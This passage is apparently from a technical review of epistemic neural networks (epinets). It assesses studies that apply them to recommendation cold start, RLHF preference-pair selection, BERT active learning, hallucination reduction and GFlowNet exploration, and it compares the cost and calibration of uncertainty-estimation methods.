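Like the bandit agents, recommendation systems collect their own data, so a system that underestimates a new video may never show it and never get the data to correct the estimate. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* describes the first test of an epinet in a live recommendation system, on Facebook Reels. The team used Thompson sampling to choose among videos that fewer than 10,000 users had seen. Feedback on such videos is sparse, since only about 1% of recommendations lead to a like. Traffic and the rates of likes and completed views all improved.

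This is the most realistic evidence that an epinet can help, but the test compared it only with a system that had no measure of uncertainty. The team left out dropout because earlier work had criticized its uncertainty estimates, and ensembles because about 100 copies of Facebook's model would have needed too much computing power. The test therefore shows that exploring with an epinet was better than not exploring in this way, but not that the epinet was the best method. Most of the team worked at Meta, which runs the system.

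An earlier study, Zhu and Van Roy's *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (2023), compared an epinet-based system with other ways of exploring on two large sets of real recommendation data. It reported at least 9% more clicks in one and 6% higher ratings in the other than the best rival methods. The system also matched the best rival with at least 29% fewer user interactions. Some of those rivals estimate uncertainty with a matrix that has a row and a column for every weight in the network, which means a trillion entries for a million weights. Zhu and Van Roy expected full-scale versions of two of them to perform about as well as the epinet but to need orders of magnitude more computation, so the epinet's advantage is mainly computational.

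### Choosing which answers people should compare

Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the language model towards responses with high predicted rewards. Each choice costs money, so it helps to ask about pairs that will improve the reward model's predictions.

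Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, applied this idea to a Gemma language model with nine billion weights. Their reward model $r$ takes a prompt $X$, a response $Y$ and an index $Z$ from 0 to 100. At $Z=0$ it gives a single best estimate. Each of the other 100 values adds the outputs of two small networks, one trainable and one fixed. For each index value, the probability that a person prefers $Y$ to $Y'$ is

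$$p(Y\succeq Y'\mid X,Z)=\frac{e^{r(Y\mid X,Z)}}{e^{r(Y\mid X,Z)}+e^{r(Y'\mid X,Z)}}$$

The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the algorithm asks about the pair of responses for which this probability varies most across the 100 index values. If half of the index values give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the variance is 0.16. If all of them give 0.5, the variance is zero. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the algorithm would choose the first pair because its variance is higher.

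With fewer than 20,000 choices, this algorithm performed as well as ordinary offline training with 200,000. But the two differ in more than their use of uncertainty, as a comparison of the study's four algorithms shows:

| Algorithm | When the models learn | Which two responses it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After collecting all the choices | Two random responses from the original model |
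| Periodic | From scratch after every 25,600 choices | Two random responses from the latest model |
| Online | After every 64 choices | Two of 16 responses from the current model, at random |
| Information-directed | After every 64 choices | The pair out of 16 with the most disagreement |

All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The online algorithm also adds a small positive constant to the training signal. Without it, performance eventually collapsed. Neither this constant nor frequent updating is related to epistemic uncertainty.

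Comparing the online algorithm with the information-directed one comes closest to isolating the effect of uncertainty. The information-directed algorithm also replaces the reward model's linear output layer with a small multilayer perceptron, but the researchers found that this change did not help the other algorithms. They conclude that online learning and uncertainty each bring enormous gains. However, they only plot the four algorithms' results, and they give the tenfold figure only for the whole package compared with offline training, so it includes the gain from online learning as well as from uncertainty.

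Some of the last step's benefit may come from avoiding near-duplicates. For a question about a sentence's sentiment, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A rule that picked responses with different meanings could have made the same choice without estimating uncertainty. Adding such a rule to the online algorithm would be a useful control.

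A reward model, rather than people, made the choices in the feedback loop and evaluated the final results. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and had been trained on real human feedback. People may choose less consistently than this simulator, or by different criteria.

By extrapolating a fitted curve, the study also projects that a million choices would match a billion offline ones, a gain of 1,000 times. The offline experiments stopped at 200,000 choices, so the projection extends the curve to 5,000 times as many choices as were tested.

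The design is an epistemic neural network but not the original epinet. Its index picks one of 100 separate small networks, whereas an epinet feeds a list of Gaussian random numbers into a single small network. The design is closer to the 2018 ensembles with prior functions, but its members all share one large network. The algorithms included neither dropout nor an epinet.

An earlier study by members of the same team suggests that how uncertainty is used matters as much as having an estimate of it. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model, which then picked the best of 100 responses. They used ten small networks to estimate uncertainty. A version of Thompson sampling, which draws two index values and requests a choice between the responses that score highest under each, needed about a tenth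 as many choices to reach the level that random pairs reached after 30,000. Asking about the pair on which the networks disagreed most worked very well at first but later fell far behind, probably because it uses questions on responses already known to be poor.

The 2026 study nevertheless used the rule based on disagreement and did not compare it with Thompson sampling. Its language model improved during training, so fewer of the 16 candidates may have been poor, which would make the weakness matter less.

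### Epinets on language models and in generative search

Tests of epinets on language models have had mixed results. The most favourable result comes from the developers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022) added an epinet to BERT, a language model with just over 100 million weights, and trained it on eight text classification tasks. At each step, the program selected four of 40 unlabelled examples to be labelled, choosing those for which predictions varied most across index values. On average, this method performed as well as training on randomly chosen examples but needed only half as many labels.

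Dropout and ensembles also significantly reduced the number of labels needed, but the epinet did at least as well and took less compute to run. When the training examples were chosen at random, the epinet did much worse and on many tasks never reached the ordinary model's final performance, so the benefit came from choosing the examples rather than from the extra network.

An independent test found a much smaller benefit. Kubík, Šuppa and Takáč (2025), in *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages*, trained BERT models to classify opinions in Slovak, Maltese, Icelandic and Turkish. Averaged over many combinations of settings, models with an epinet improved the F1 score, a standard accuracy measure, by 2.39% using 87.59% of the data, compared with 1.89% using 90.72% for models without one. Choosing examples by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which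 does not require an epinet, improved the score by 2.28%. Two rules based on disagreement between index values improved it by 2.32% and 2.26%, with slightly fewer labels. The researchers trained each model only three times, so differences this small may be due to chance.

On hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, an epinet made matters worse. Verma, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing LLM Hallucinations using Epistemic Neural Networks*, froze Llama-2, a language model with seven billion weights, and trained an epinet to help predict the next token. They combined it with DoLa, a method that improves factual accuracy by comparing the outputs of early and late layers. These are the scores on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions:

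| Model | One best answer | Several correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.285 | 0.434 |
| Llama-2 with DoLa | 0.312 | 0.621 |
| With DoLa and epinet, after 1 pass through the data | 0.313 | 0.611 |
| With DoLa and epinet, after 50 passes | 0.251 | 0.481 |
| With DoLa and epinet, after 100 passes | 0.273 | 0.385 |

After 100 passes, the scores were below even those of Llama-2 alone. Verma and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because memory limits restricted them to about 67,000 tokens of training text. The decline with further training fits that explanation. The test measured only which answers the model chose. It did not measure whether predictions varied more across index values for false answers, which a warning system would need.

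*Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (Muhammad and Lahlou, 2025), by another independent group, tests epinets in GFlowNets. These networks build an object step by step, and training aims to make the probability of each object proportional to its reward. They are useful for finding a variety of promising molecules, for example, but they often get stuck on the first good kind they find. The tests used grids with high rewards near the corners. On an 8 by 8 grid, a GFlowNet with a standard epinet found all four rewarding regions, while the ordinary one found only those near its starting corner. On a 16 by 16 grid with a limited number of tries, the standard epinet did about as badly as the ordinary network, but a modified version found every region. It used one randomly chosen prior network instead of a weighted sum of them all.

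The gains shrank on harder problems. On the two largest grids, the standard epinet reduced the error in the learned distribution by 5% and 6%. In a task of generating balanced strings of brackets, the epinet increased the number of different valid strings from 207 to 260 at length 16, but only from 120 to 135 at length 32.

### Good decisions with badly scaled uncertainty

None of this shows that an epinet's uncertainty bands have the right width. The algorithm chooses the pair with the most disagreement, so only the ranking of the pairs by disagreement matters. If every spread in the 2026 study had been ten times too small, the algorithm would have chosen the same pairs and learned the same things. But a nominal 95% band that is ten times too narrow contains the truth only about 16% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors.

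Thompson sampling does depend on the size of the spread, but it tolerates large errors. In the example with options A and B, suppose the correct spread for B is 0.2. The table shows what happens if the model gets it wrong:

| Spread the model gives | Chance of trying B in a round | Coverage of a nominal 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 40% | Over 99.9% |

All three agents will soon find out whether B is any good. But an agent with a spread of 0.02 would almost never try B, so success in a bandit is some evidence that an agent is not extremely overconfident about promising options. Success is little evidence about overconfidence on poor options, because the agent can safely ignore them as long as it knows they are poor.

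A learning agent can also correct its mistakes, because trying an overrated option produces data that lowers the agent's estimate of it. An engineer who relies on an uncertainty band to decide whether a bridge is safe may not get the chance to correct a mistake. The decision studies measured regret, clicks, win rates or accuracy, but not coverage.

### What each method costs

Epinets have a clearer advantage in cost than in the quality of their uncertainty:

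| Method | Training | Stored weights | Work for each prediction | Can an existing model be kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Bayesian network | At best about as long as ordinary training, often far longer | A full set for every sample | A full pass for every sample | As a starting point, or with most weights fixed |
| Mean-field inference | One run with twice as many learned numbers | Twice as many | A full pass for every sample | Usually not without retraining |
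| Monte Carlo dropout | One ordinary run | No more than usual | A full pass for every run, often 10 to 50 | Yes, if it was trained with dropout |
| Deep ensemble | One run for every copy | A full set for every copy | A full pass for every copy | As one of the copies |
| Epinet | A short extra run, or joint training | 22 to 36% more for ResNet-50 | One full pass, plus a small one for every index value | Yes, with its weights frozen |

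On ImageNet, ten dropout runs of a ResNet-50 take about five times as much computation as one run with an epinet and 1,000 index values. The epinet also needed less computation than dropout and sampling in the tests on physics problems.

Most of this saving in computation comes from running the large network once and varying only what follows, which other methods can do too. The 100 small networks in the 2026 reward model share one large network and add well under 5% to its number of weights, by the researchers' estimate. Applying dropout only before the last layer would take similarly little computation, although it was poorly calibrated on corrupted photographs. A fair test of the epinet's design would compare it with these methods, using equal computation, instead of with full ensembles.

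Epinets are also no longer special in letting engineers keep an existing model. Many engineers adapt large language models by training small sets of added weights, known as LoRA adapters. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that makes trained adapters Bayesian without retraining. In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026) leave the large model unchanged. They estimate its uncertainty from how much several small draft models disagree with one another and with the large model. On a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced the error of the estimates by up to 37% compared with other methods, with negligible extra computation for each prediction.

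The table also leaves out the work of tuning, especially of the prior network's scale. Each setting takes little computation to try if the base network is frozen, but judging it requires a test that reveals poor uncertainty estimates, such as one that uses repeated labels or a trial run of the decisions themselves. Such a test may be easy for a recommendation system that tests changes on live traffic every day, but for a medical model with one label per patient, it could cost more than the epinet saves in computation.
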